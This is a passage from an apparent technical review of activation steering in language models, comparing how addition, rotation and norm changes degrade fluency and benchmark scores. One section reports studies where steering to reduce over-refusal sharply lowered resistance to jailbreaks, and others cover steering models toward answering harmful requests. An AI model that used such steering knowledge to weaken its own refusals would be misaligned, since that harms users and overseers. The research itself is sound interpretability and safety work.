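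| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Following the curve kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to natural ones, and the probability moved from Tuesday to Wednesday, Thursday and Friday in turn. On the straight line, the probability jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any valid answer.

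Wurgaft and colleagues also started with a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For three of the four tasks, the activations they found followed the fitted curve fairly well, with R² between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for the fourth task, ages, with R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

These experiments separate the size of a change from where the activation ends up, which vary together in ordinary steering. On the straight line, the outputs were worst around the middle. Near the end of the path, the activation is furthest from its starting point, but the output is natural again because the path ends at an average of real activations. So for these tasks, the size of the change alone can't explain the unnatural outputs.

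Ordinary steering, however, has no natural endpoint. A larger α moves the activation further along the line, past any activation that text produces, and Wurgaft and colleagues didn't test steering that far. Their tasks also have a known order and a short list of answers, whereas it is less clear what curve to fit for sycophancy.

Sarfati and colleagues found a similar effect with their lists of numbers. They steered activations for a mean of 300 halfway towards those for a mean of 700, aiming for a bell curve around 500 with the same spread. Steering along a straight line made the bell curve much wider, while the curved path kept the spread closer to its target. They describe steering last-layer activations, which are followed only by the final normalization and one matrix. If that is where they steered, a straight path can distort the output even when there are no later layers that could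 process an unfamiliar activation incorrectly.

### Keeping within the usual range

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, limited each push instead of repairing it afterwards. They collected activations from prompts on which the model already showed the target behaviour, then measured each activation's distance from the centre of that group, scaled by how much the group varies in that direction (the Mahalanobis distance). A deviation of 3 counts as 3 along a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but as 0.3 along one with a standard deviation of 10.

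Their threshold is the distance that 95% of the group falls within. For each token and layer, they use the largest α that keeps the steered activation within that distance. If no α does, they use the one that brings the activation closest. An activation therefore gets a smaller push if it starts near the far edge than if it starts on the near side.

Vogels and colleagues compared this with fixed strengths and with MERA, which also adapts α to each activation. However, MERA chooses α so that the activation's component along the steering vector reaches a preset target, regardless of where the activation ends up. The table shows their results for written answers, averaged over three behaviours and six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters.

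| Method | Share of unwanted answers corrected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Within the usual range | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| Fixed, α = 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed, α = 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

Limiting the distance changed behaviour by far the most and raised perplexity only slightly compared with fixed steering. With MERA, the model sometimes collapsed completely, which the average does not show. On the refusal task, Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 27.5 with MERA and 5.4 with the distance limit.

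Strength alone doesn't explain these collapses. MERA's average α in Gemma 2 2B was nearly the same for all three behaviours, at 0.27 or 0.28, but perplexity was 6.1 for hallucination, 3.9 for short-term rewards and 18.1 for refusal. With the distance limit, the average α for short-term rewards was higher, at 0.33, and the text remained readable. These results would fit if distance from ordinary activations matters more than α, but the steering vectors also differ between behaviours in length and direction, and either difference could produce the same pattern.

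The comparison also lacks an important control, a method that steers with the same average strength as the distance-limited method but ignores where the activations are. MERA isn't a fair substitute, because Vogels and colleagues calibrated its target on a spam-detection task, and a badly chosen target could itself cause the collapses. Their distance measure also covers only the directions that account for 40% of the variation in activations, so a steered activation can be well within the limit but far outside the usual range along the other directions.

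### Small pushes that the network absorbs

Under the off-distribution explanation, damage could grow smoothly or set in suddenly when a push crosses the boundary of a stable region. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* reports that the output jumps as an activation moves from one prompt's value to another's, if the prompts' last words lead to different continuations, as in "was very" and "was in". For near-synonyms such as "mist" and "dust", the output changes at a steady rate. The jump is smoother but still visible when the activation is changed at the seventh layer instead of the first. Several model families show this pattern, but Gemma does not.

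Later layers help absorb small changes. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracked an added vector through the layers after the injection. The component along the vector shrank exponentially, and the activation turned back towards its unsteered direction. Growth of the residual stream could explain the turning, since a fixed vector changes the direction of a larger activation less, but it can't explain why the component shrank. The later layers must have written something that partly cancelled it. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also reports that later layers partly repair disturbances to a few directions closely tied to the prediction.

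*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether steering moves activations out of a stable region. It rotates activations at the second layer of Gemma 2 9B towards various directions, keeping their length fixed, and measures the change at the second-to-last layer. The directions include the difference-of-means vectors used in steering, for concepts such as wealth and gender. Small rotations had little effect, and larger ones had much more. The wealth and gender vectors produced a larger change than random directions at every angle.

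They also tested mixtures of two directions. Suppose the response depends on |x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ, where x and y are the components along two equally sensitive directions. If p = 2, only the total length of the push matters, so a mixture has the same effect as an equally long push along one direction. If p is larger, a mixture needs a longer push to have the same effect. They measured p at about 2.3 for difference-of-means vectors across six models, and at about 2 for random directions. At p = 2.3, an even mixture needs a push only about 5% longer. This difference is small, but it fits a theory in which networks suppress small stray signals while letting real features through.

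Real steering vectors push activations out of the flat zone, and sooner than random vectors do, but this doesn't show that the damage begins at the boundary. Steering has to push activations out of the flat zone to change the model's behaviour at all, so the boundary may mark the start of the intended effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim set the threshold for each pair of directions at half of the weaker one's largest response, which guarantees that both will cross it. They usually changed one token in a five-token prompt, at an early layer, so their angles don't convert directly into safe strengths for a long answer steered at a middle layer.

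A sharp boundary also doesn't explain incoherence. In the experiments on stable regions, the activation on the other side of the boundary comes from another real prompt, and the model's output there makes sense. Crossing such a boundary would therefore produce a fluent response to a different prompt. To explain endless repetition, we also have to assume that strong interventions push activations outside all the regions that correspond to real text.

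### What would count against the explanation

Distance alone is probably too simple a measure. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports that GPT-2's output is much more sensitive to changes along the difference between two real activations than along random directions. From the third layer on, this holds even when the random directions have the same pattern of variation as real activations. Random changes should move activations out of their ordinary region at least as quickly, yet they affect the output less. But a step towards another real activation should change the model's predictions, so greater sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean damage.

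A better test would directly measure the distance that Xu and colleagues had to estimate by fitting. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high loss in their diffusion model could indicate unusual activations, so that loss could serve as the measure. One could then compare steering vectors of equal relative strength. If the vectors that produced higher-loss activations lowered GSM8K scores no more than the others, that would be evidence against the off-distribution explanation.

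Cleaning could provide another test. If it restored fluency but left mathematics accuracy as low as before, unusual activations would explain the broken text but not the lost reasoning. Moderate strengths would be the most useful to examine. In Raj's experiments, settings chosen to stay within a 3-point budget still lowered GSM8K accuracy by 10 points on average. If the activations under those settings were within the usual range, something else would have to explain the loss.

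## Is the changed size of the activations to blame?

The change in size is only slightly to blame. Adding a long steering vector makes an activation longer and also changes its direction, and the cleaning experiments couldn't show which change mattered. Experiments that vary angle and length separately suggest that the change in direction causes most of the degradation. At high strengths, activations that are longer than normal work better than those of normal length.

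### How a long vector dilutes an activation

The norm of a steered activation follows from

‖h + αv‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α(h·v) + α²‖v‖²

If the steering vector is perpendicular to the activation, the middle term is zero and the Pythagorean theorem gives the new norm. Suppose an activation has norm 100 and, for simplicity, that the next normalization layer rescales every activation to norm 100.

| Length of added vector | Norm of the sum | Angle turned | Original content after rescaling |
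|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0° | 100% |
| 30 | 104 | 17° | 96% |
| 100 | 141 | 45° | 71% |
| 300 | 316 | 72° | 32% |

The sum still contains the original activation at full length, but the next block receives a rescaled copy in which the original content has shrunk to 71% or 32% of its usual size. The differences between tokens shrink too. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the formula for small changes, in which normalization divides them by the activation's norm and removes any change that only lengthens or shortens the activation. If two tokens' activations differ by 20 units at right angles to the activations themselves, a push of length 300 reduces the difference the next block receives to about 6.

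A similar effect occurs in video generators, where a single entry of an activation can be far larger than the others. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives that an entry of size A shrinks the rest by a factor of about 1/√(1 + A²/E), where E is the sum of the squares of the other entries. The same formula applies to a perpendicular steering vector. Amplifying the large entry at selected tokens weakened the blocks' contributions to the stream, and erasing it strengthened them.

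Real steering vectors are rarely exactly perpendicular to the activations, so the same vector changes different tokens' norms by different amounts. It can even shorten an activation. If an activation of norm 100 has a component of −60 along the steering direction, adding 100 units leaves a norm of about 89. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) objects to addition partly because the person who sets α doesn't control how much each norm changes.

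Restoring the original norm after adding the vector does not prevent dilution, because dilution depends on the angle by which the activation turns. The last column of the table is the cosine of that angle. Turning an activation by 45 degrees leaves 71% of the original content whether or not the activation also gets longer, and the next block receives exactly the same input in both cases.

### Turning without stretching

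Several methods nevertheless rotate activations at a fixed norm, and they often preserve benchmark scores well. *Angular Steering* does this within a fixed plane. One axis is a difference-of-means direction, and the other captures how that direction varies from layer to layer. The method rotates the part of the activation in the plane to a chosen angle and leaves the rest unchanged. It applies this rotation to the normalized copies that the blocks read, so the residual stream changes only through the blocks' outputs.

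An adaptive version rotates only the activations that already point towards the target direction. Across six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, it kept scores on small benchmarks close to normal at nearly every angle, except in Qwen2.5 3B, which did worse on every test at angles between 160 and 280 degrees. The scores may have stayed high partly because the method rarely intervened. The target direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones, so the adaptive version would leave the activations for most ordinary benchmark questions unchanged.

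The non-adaptive version, which rotates every activation, is a harsher test. Models of 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent at all angles, but Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B often wrote incoherent text across a wide range of angles, sometimes in languages other than the prompt's. The rotation didn't change any activation's norm, so preserving the norm isn't enough to keep a model coherent.

In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) also rotate activations in a fixed plane, but only at layers where the two groups of example prompts lie on opposite sides of zero along the steering direction. They compared this with other methods in eight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, using each method at the setting that changed the target behaviour most. The table gives accuracy on 100 GSM8K questions and 100 MMLU questions for three of the models.

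| GSM8K / MMLU (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 85 / 66 | 88 / 61 | 70 / 54 |
| Addition | 64 / 51 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Directional ablation | 86 / 67 | 82 / 62 | 65 / 56 |
| Angular Steering | 64 / 51 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Angular Steering, adaptive | 88 / 67 | 85 / 52 | 8 / 13 |
| Selective Steering | 88 / 66 | 88 / 61 | 69 / 54 |

Selective Steering preserved capability very well, and its perplexity stayed below the paper's threshold of 2 at all 36 angles tested, whereas both versions of Angular Steering often exceeded it. But low perplexity doesn't rule out repetition. In Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of four-token sequences were repeats under Selective Steering, compared with 0.2% under ablation.

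Dang and Ngo credit part of the improvement to norm preservation, arguing that Angular Steering doesn't preserve the norm. Their proof shows only that the method changes the activation, not that it changes the norm. Angular Steering replaces the part of the activation in the steering plane with a vector of equal length in that plane and keeps the rest, so by Pythagoras the norm stays the same.

The benefit must therefore come from something else. It may come from the choice of layers, since Dang and Ngo warn that steering every layer can make smaller models incoherent. It may also come from the type of rotation. Selective Steering turns every activation by the same angle, which preserves the differences between them, while Angular Steering turns them all to the same final angle, which erases their differences in direction within the plane.

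The other rows don't show an advantage for preserving the norm either. Ablation shortens activations but scored close to Selective Steering on these tests, though it changed the target behaviour less. Addition and non-adaptive Angular Steering had identical scores on all five benchmarks in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B, which would be unlikely if a changed norm were the main cause of the damage.

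You and colleagues rotate each activation directly towards the target, in the plane that contains both. If θ is the angle between the activation and the target direction u, the new activation is

‖h‖ · [sin((1 − t)θ) · h/‖h‖ + sin(tθ) · u] / sin θ

where t is how far to turn, from 0 (no change) to 1 (all the way to u). A gate sets t separately for each token, so activations that already point the right way get little or no rotation.

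With tuned settings, the fixed-norm method raised the MMLU score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 60.6% to 62.1%. Ordinary addition, also tuned, scored 60.7%. Since neither method lowered the score, this test can't show whether keeping the norm fixed prevents harm to capability.

Varying the maximum rotation gives more useful evidence. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, You and colleagues steered towards truthful answers and had two other models judge whether the answers were true and whether they were informative.

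| Maximum rotation (share of the way to the target) | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 38% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 49% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 72% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 97% | 12% |

The norm was identical in every row, yet strong rotation made the answers nearly useless. The model seems to have avoided falsehoods by saying very little. We would expect this loss of usefulness if dilution were the cause, because an activation rotated fully to the target keeps nothing of its original direction.

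You et al. compared rotation with addition at equal distortion, measured by the loss of effective rank, which is roughly how many directions a set of activations spreads over. Rotation scored 8 to 10 percentage points higher than addition on multiple-choice questions about truthfulness. But the two methods also turn individual tokens' activations by different amounts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the norm.

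*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports the result that looks most favourable to norm preservation, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of the norm. Restoring the original norm after steering and applying a second correction together cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third. The second correction limits how far the activation can move along the steering vector. This weakens the steering, which would lower perplexity whatever happened to the norm.

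### Changing the angle and the norm separately

To separate the two effects, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, write a steered activation as

m‖h‖ · (γu + √(1 − γ²) w)

Here u is a unit vector along the steering direction, and w is a unit vector along the rest of the original activation. The number γ is the cosine of the angle between the steered activation and u, so it sets the direction, while m multiplies the norm. With γ = 0.7, the component along w is 71% as long as the steered activation, as in the example with a vector of length 100.

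They compared six methods:

| Method | Keeps the norm | Gives every token the same γ |
|---|---|---|
| Addition with one α for all tokens | No | No |
| The same addition, then rescaling to the old norm | Yes | No |
| Addition with α fitted to each token | No | Yes |
| Rotation to a set γ | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation of every token by the same angle | Yes | No |
| Rotation to a set γ, with the norm multiplied by m | No, unless m = 1 | Yes |

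When a method gave tokens different values of γ, Aparin and Gaintseva adjusted its strength until the average γ matched the target. They tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and steered every token at a layer three quarters of the way through the model. The target behaviours came from four datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. They measured damage by perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

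Before steering anything, they checked where the models represent these concepts. They trained one linear classifier on the full activations, another on activations rescaled to length 1, and a third on the norm alone. In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, rescaling changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the classifiers for sentiment in film reviews scored 92.0% on full activations, 92.5% on rescaled ones and 45.2% on norms. Across all combinations, the classifiers trained on norms scored between 45% and 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

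So the direction of an activation carries these concepts and its norm doesn't, at least not in a form a linear classifier can use. This supports the motivation for rotation methods, but it doesn't mean a model works equally well at any norm.

At the steered layer, the standard deviation of the activation norm at a prompt's last token was 6% to 9% of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models, but 53% in Gemma 2 9B. Aparin and Gaintseva think Gemma's norms vary more because Gemma 2 also normalizes the output of each block. The relative strength η of a fixed vector therefore varies considerably between prompts in Gemma.

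The most direct test compared fitted addition with rotation to the same γ. Both methods give each token's activation the same direction, so only the norm differs. For an activation that starts perpendicular to u, fitted addition increases the norm by 5% at γ = 0.3 and by 40% at γ = 0.7. At low γ the two methods did about equally well. At high γ, rotation usually led to much higher perplexity and lower MMLU scores than fitted addition, so preserving the norm made the damage worse.

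Aparin and Gaintseva then held γ fixed and varied only m. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, averaged over models and datasets. The second column gives the η that would produce the same γ by addition if the activation started perpendicular to the vector.

| γ | Equivalent η | m = 0.9 | m = 1.0 | m = 1.1 | m = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
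| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At γ = 0.7, a 20% larger norm lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and was the best of the four settings in every run. Changing the norm hardly affected the target behaviour, with scores varying by at most 2.5 percentage points across the values of m. Since m = 1.2 was the largest value tested, the best norm could be higher.

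But a model whose perplexity is 83.5 times normal is still broken. In these experiments, the angle affected perplexity far more than the norm did. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.7 at a fixed norm multiplied perplexity by 19, while a larger norm lowered it by a factor of 1.8.

Another test kept the norm and γ fixed and rotated only the rest of the activation, the part along w. A rotation of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) raised perplexity by a further 22% or 23% on average and lowered MMLU accuracy by a little over a percentage point. Perplexity rose more, by 32% to 43%, when the rotation was towards directions along which activations normally vary a lot. These averages come from only eight sets of runs, but they show that disturbing the rest of the activation does harm even when the norm and the push towards the concept don't change.

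At equal angles, the 70-billion-parameter Llama degraded more than the average model. With γ = 0.7 and an unchanged norm, its perplexity was 453 times normal. This result seems to conflict with the evidence that larger models tolerate stronger steering. It may be partly because larger models start from a lower perplexity, so the same final value gives a higher ratio.

Rescaling after ordinary addition made little difference to perplexity or the target behaviour, which is puzzling because it also changes the norm and leaves the direction alone. The first token may be the reason. In some models its activation can be hundreds of times longer than the others, so adding a fixed vector barely turns it, while a method that sets γ for every token turns it as far as the rest. If turning the first token causes much of the collapse, the norm might matter mainly once that token has been turned, though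 Aparin and Gaintseva don't test this.

The experiments covered one layer per model, one way of building steering vectors and only a few concepts, so the best norm could well be different for other layers, methods or concepts.

### How the norm can matter at all

Each block rescales its input, so multiplying an activation by 1.2 doesn't change what the next block computes. But each later block adds its output to the stream, and the larger the stream's norm, the less that output can change the stream's direction. For example, a perpendicular output of norm 20 turns a stream of norm 100 by 11 degrees, one of norm 141 by 8 degrees and one of norm 316 by less than 4 degrees.

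The final normalization layer also discards the norm, so only the proportions between the parts of the stream affect the prediction. Multiplying every token's activation by 1.2 therefore has the same effect as leaving the norm alone and shrinking the output of every later block to 1/1.2, or 83%, of its size. (This ignores a tiny constant in the normalization formula that prevents division by zero.)

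The later blocks' outputs make up a large share of the final activation. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the average activation norm in Llama 3.2 1B grows from about 9 at the first layer to 942 at the last. Shrinking the later blocks' outputs by a sixth could easily affect the generated text.

Aparin and Gaintseva offer a different hypothesis, which they haven't tested, that the norm reflects how much information an activation can hold. Forcing a strong concept into an activation of fixed norm would then leave less room for everything else, and a larger norm would provide more room. But multiplying the whole activation by 1.2 enlarges the concept and the remaining content equally, so their proportions and the input to the next block stay the same. Any extra capacity would have to work through the changed weight of later outputs.

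That changed weight may be enough to explain the results without appealing to capacity. At γ = 0.1, later blocks receive nearly ordinary inputs and their outputs are useful, so shrinking those outputs should do slight harm. At γ = 0.7, the inputs are so distorted that the outputs may do more harm than good, and if so, shrinking them should help. This matches the table, where a larger norm slightly raised perplexity at γ = 0.1 and lowered it substantially at γ = 0.7. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation either. One test would be to shrink the outputs of one later block at a time and see for which blocks this improves the text.

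Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output. The typical cosine between the two outputs was −0.15 to −0.3, and the correction grew roughly in proportion to what the previous layer had added. They think this helps explain why steering needs such large amplification. A larger norm would weaken these corrections, which should make the text worse if they were still repairing it. But perplexity was lower at γ = 0.7, which suggests that any useful repairs no longer outweighed the harm from other outputs.

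The results on rotation and larger norms don't really conflict. At low strengths, adding a vector barely changes the norm, so preserving the norm makes little difference. For example, a perpendicular vector with η = 0.3 lengthens the activation by only 4%. At high strengths, the activation has turned so far that restoring the norm can't recover the diluted content. Restoring it also gives more weight to the outputs that later blocks compute from distorted inputs. Some rotation methods probably score well on benchmarks because they rotate fewer activations, choose layers well and control the angle for each token.

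The change in norm is also too small to explain some of the failures under ordinary addition. When Bhandari and Wade steered Qwen2.5 7B, it worked normally at η = 0.15 and failed at the next strength tested, about 0.22. If the vector was roughly perpendicular to the activations, a strength of 0.22 made them about 2.5% longer, well within their normal variation. Even if the long activations of first tokens had made the measured η half its true value, the steered activations would have been only about 10% longer.

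## Does the steering direction change things nobody meant to change?

A vector built for one behaviour regularly changes others, such as sycophancy, political opinions and resistance to jailbreaks. This overlap between directions is called entanglement. It is less clear whether entanglement also causes the loss of general capability.

Entanglement could explain damage that the off-distribution explanation can't. A steered activation can stay within the range that ordinary text produces and still give later layers wrong information, for example that the text is in French when it isn't.

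### More features than dimensions

An activation with 4,096 entries has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model probably represents far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, it stores the extra ones in directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which a high-dimensional space has in enormous numbers. The overlaps do little harm in ordinary text because most features are inactive on any given token. Features for pastry and tax law, for example, are rarely active together.

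Steering makes one direction very active on every token, so even a small overlap with another feature's direction can matter. Suppose the steering direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction for French text. Suppose also that activations have a norm of 100, and that their component along the French direction is normally 10 in French text and 0 elsewhere. A push of length s then adds a false French signal of 0.1s to every token. The table assumes that the push is perpendicular to the activation and that the next normalization layer rescales the steered activation to norm 100.

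| Length of push | False signal added | False signal after rescaling | Real signal of 10 after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 30 | 3 | 2.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 300 | 30 | 9.5 | 3.2 |

When the steering vector has length 10, the false French signal is a tenth the size of the real one, and later layers can probably ignore it. At length 100 the two are equally large, so English text looks as French as French text normally does. One steering vector can overlap by 0.1 with up to 100 mutually perpendicular directions, so it can distort many features at once.

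Entanglement therefore also predicts that weak steering does little harm and strong steering does a lot, so we can't distinguish it from the off-distribution explanation by the shape of a damage curve. Wolf and colleagues assume that steering shifts the logits of unrelated answers at random, which is one way to model the sum of many small overlaps.

### What else the examples put into the vector

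A difference-of-means vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples, whether or not it belongs to the target behaviour. Suppose the examples are multiple-choice questions, and the answer that shows the behaviour is "A" in 60% of them. If a and b are the model's activations for the two letters, the average difference includes

0.6(a − b) + 0.4(b − a) = 0.2(a − b)

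so the vector also pushes the model towards answering "A". Adding more questions reduces random noise but leaves this term unchanged. Balancing the letters removes it, but differences in topic, length or tone are harder to balance.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) splits steering vectors into components that people can interpret separately. Vectors from a set of biomedical questions contained components for diseases, treatments, signalling pathways and the framing of findings in research papers. Those from a safety dataset contained components for hacking, explosives, trafficking, misinformation and rejection. The same families of concepts appeared with a different random seed, though the number of components varied. Some of these components may belong to the target concept, but someone who wants a model to refuse more may not want to steer it toward the concept of explosives as well.

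The direction of a steering vector also depends on how the example prompts are worded. Braun used seven types of prompt to build vectors for the same behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well on average. So either at least part of each vector reflects the prompt format, or several directions can steer the same behaviour.

A vector can also capture the wrong behaviour. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested vectors meant to keep models truthful when a user disagrees. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with the user wrong and one with the user right, and scored the answers of Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite in two ways. Steering helped when the user was wrong in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of them it also lowered the score when the user was right, as if the vector encoded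 disagreement rather than truth. In a test with only mistaken users, all four would have looked like successes. When people rated written answers, the result for DeepSeek was more favourable. With steering, it corrected mistaken users 17 percentage points more often and did no worse with users who were right.

### Side effects on other behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects more broadly. They used five methods to steer Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B towards answering harmful requests, or away from hallucination or social bias. They then tested the steered models on 17 datasets and calculated the typical side effect as

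√(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

over all datasets outside the steered category. This counts improvements as well as losses. If three scores stay the same and a fourth changes by 10 points, the result is 5.

The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as sycophancy and attempts to prolong the conversation, and in moral and political judgments. The largest average change for a category was more than 10 points in Llama and about 5 in the other two models. Some side effects had no obvious link to the target. For example, steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

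In Siu and colleagues' experiments, reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points on average, which seems to count against entanglement as the cause of capability loss. But both reasoning tests were multiple-choice, which can miss damage to longer reasoning. The researchers had also discarded candidate directions that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. When they skipped this check, side effects often more than doubled, so the check probably removed many of the directions that would have harmed reasoning.

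If overlap between directions causes these effects, the cosine between two steering vectors should predict how much steering one behaviour changes the other. Raj tested this for all 42 ordered pairs of seven behaviours, at seven depths in each of four models, giving 1,176 measurements. Every push had a relative strength η of 0.2.

The rank correlation between the cosine similarity of two steering vectors and their side effects on each other's behaviours was only 0.29. Vectors that pointed the same way tended to move each other's behaviours the same way, but the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect, with a correlation of 0.04 when signs were ignored. Side effects were largest about 42% of the way through the model, averaging 3.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 at the other depths. Steering also worked best at that depth for most behaviours in three of the four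 models, so choosing the most effective layer may also mean choosing the one with the largest side effects.

These results don't rule out entanglement, because cosine is a crude measure of it. Cosine treats all directions alike, but later layers may amplify a small overlap in one direction and be unaffected by a large overlap in another. Two vectors can also have a high cosine just because their examples share a format. Most of the side effects were also small, and noise in them would weaken any correlation with cosine.

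### Harm that ordinary benchmarks miss

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) distinguish three kinds of specificity that a steered model should have. General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it keeps behaviours closely related to the steered one, and robustness specificity means that it keeps them even when someone tries to break them.

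One of their tests concerns over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They steered four models to answer such requests. The example sets also included refusals of harmful requests, so that the vector would preserve those refusals. The table gives the changes, in percentage points, for a difference-of-means vector.

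| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests answered | +8 | +10 | +32 | +18 |
| MMLU | −7 | −3 | +1 | 0 |
| GSM8K | +5 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Safety on harmful requests | −4 | −2 | −8 | +4 |
| Safety on the same kind of request with a jailbreak | −28 | −16 | −15 | −16 |

None of the changes on MMLU or GSM8K was statistically significant. Safety on plain harmful requests mostly held up, but safety on jailbroken requests fell sharply in all four models, from 55% to 27% in the Llama 8B model.

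Goyal and Daumé plotted Qwen's activations to find out why. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, and the activations of disguised requests lay close to those of harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests therefore does the same for disguised ones. A similar pattern appeared when they steered models to rely more on the text in the prompt than on what they learned in training. The models became better at using relevant text, but irrelevant text also misled them more.

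These are clear cases of entanglement with little loss of general capability. But the steering strengths were moderate, because Goyal and Daumé chose them to balance the target behaviour against the related one.

One type of vector, trained directly to make the desired answers more likely, did damage general capability in Qwen. MMLU fell from 62% to 33%, GSM8K fell from 19% to 2%, and perplexity rose from 3.8 to 16, while over-refusal barely decreased. The same training method caused no significant loss in the other three models, so the method alone can't explain the damage. Qwen's vector may have pointed in a bad direction, or the push may have been larger than in the other models.

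### A small part of the vector does much of the disruption

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for the harmful part of a steering vector directly. They picked a token that signals the target behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and defined a loss

L(v) = −log p(token)

averaged over a dozen prompts, where v is the steering vector. The second derivatives of L with respect to the entries of v form a matrix, which they call the steering Hessian. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues (ignoring sign) are the "sharp" directions, along which the loss curves most steeply. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the largest eigenvalue they estimated was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest.

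Their correction removes the part of the vector that lies along the 15 sharpest directions:

v_cleaned = v − Pv

where P projects onto those directions. The removed part typically accounts for 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. In one Llama 3.1 8B case the share was 2.6%. The sharp part was then 16% as long as the vector (√0.026), and removing it shortened the vector by just over 1%.

At α = 3, that small change made the Llama model's next-token predictions diverge only a quarter to a third as much from the unsteered ones. If the quadratic law held at this strength, the sharp part would have to be about 75 to 110 times as disruptive per unit of squared length as the rest.

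The cleaned vector also gave better results than the original in all 25 comparisons of written answers, for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. On refusal, the original vector had the opposite of its intended effect in two models:

| Harmful requests refused | Unsteered | Original vector | Cleaned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

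The ranges cover different layers. In one case, removing just the sharpest direction raised Qwen's refusal rate from 44% to 90%. Cleaning also reduced the side effect of refusing harmless requests. Under strong steering towards refusal, Qwen fully refused 53% of them with the original vector and 6% with the cleaned one.

Azizi and colleagues argue that sharp directions carry surface features such as wording and answer format. If so, the damage comes from contaminated examples, and cleaning works because it removes that contamination from the vector. But the calculation finds sensitive directions regardless of what they represent, so the later layers might strongly amplify a sharp direction that corresponds to no feature.

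Steering with the sharp part alone reversed the intended behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs, and in refusal tests at α = 5 it made 70% to 100% of the answers incoherent. These results are inconclusive because Azizi and colleagues first scaled the sharp part up to a standard length. In the Llama case above, scaling it to the original vector's length would make it about six times as long as it is within that vector. The removal experiment is better evidence because it changes the vector so little.

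Removing any 15 directions might have helped, so the experiment needs a control. The closest control removed the 15 directions along which activations vary most in Wikipedia text. In the one reported case, this left the vector pushing slightly away from the target behaviour, while removing the sharp directions left the vector pushing slightly towards that behaviour. The two sets of directions overlapped no more than random sets would.

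The improvement is in behaviour and similarity to the unsteered model, neither of which measures capability. Comparing GSM8K scores with and without the sharp part would show whether that part also causes the loss of reasoning accuracy.

### Random vectors as a test

Replacing the steering vector with a random vector of the same length can separate entanglement from the off-distribution explanation, because a random vector overlaps only slightly with any particular feature. In Qwen3 14B, Luo, Liang and Xuan found that the cosines between random directions and a steering vector had a standard deviation of 0.014. A random vector of length 100 would therefore typically add a false signal of about 1.4 to the French direction, compared with 10 in the earlier example.

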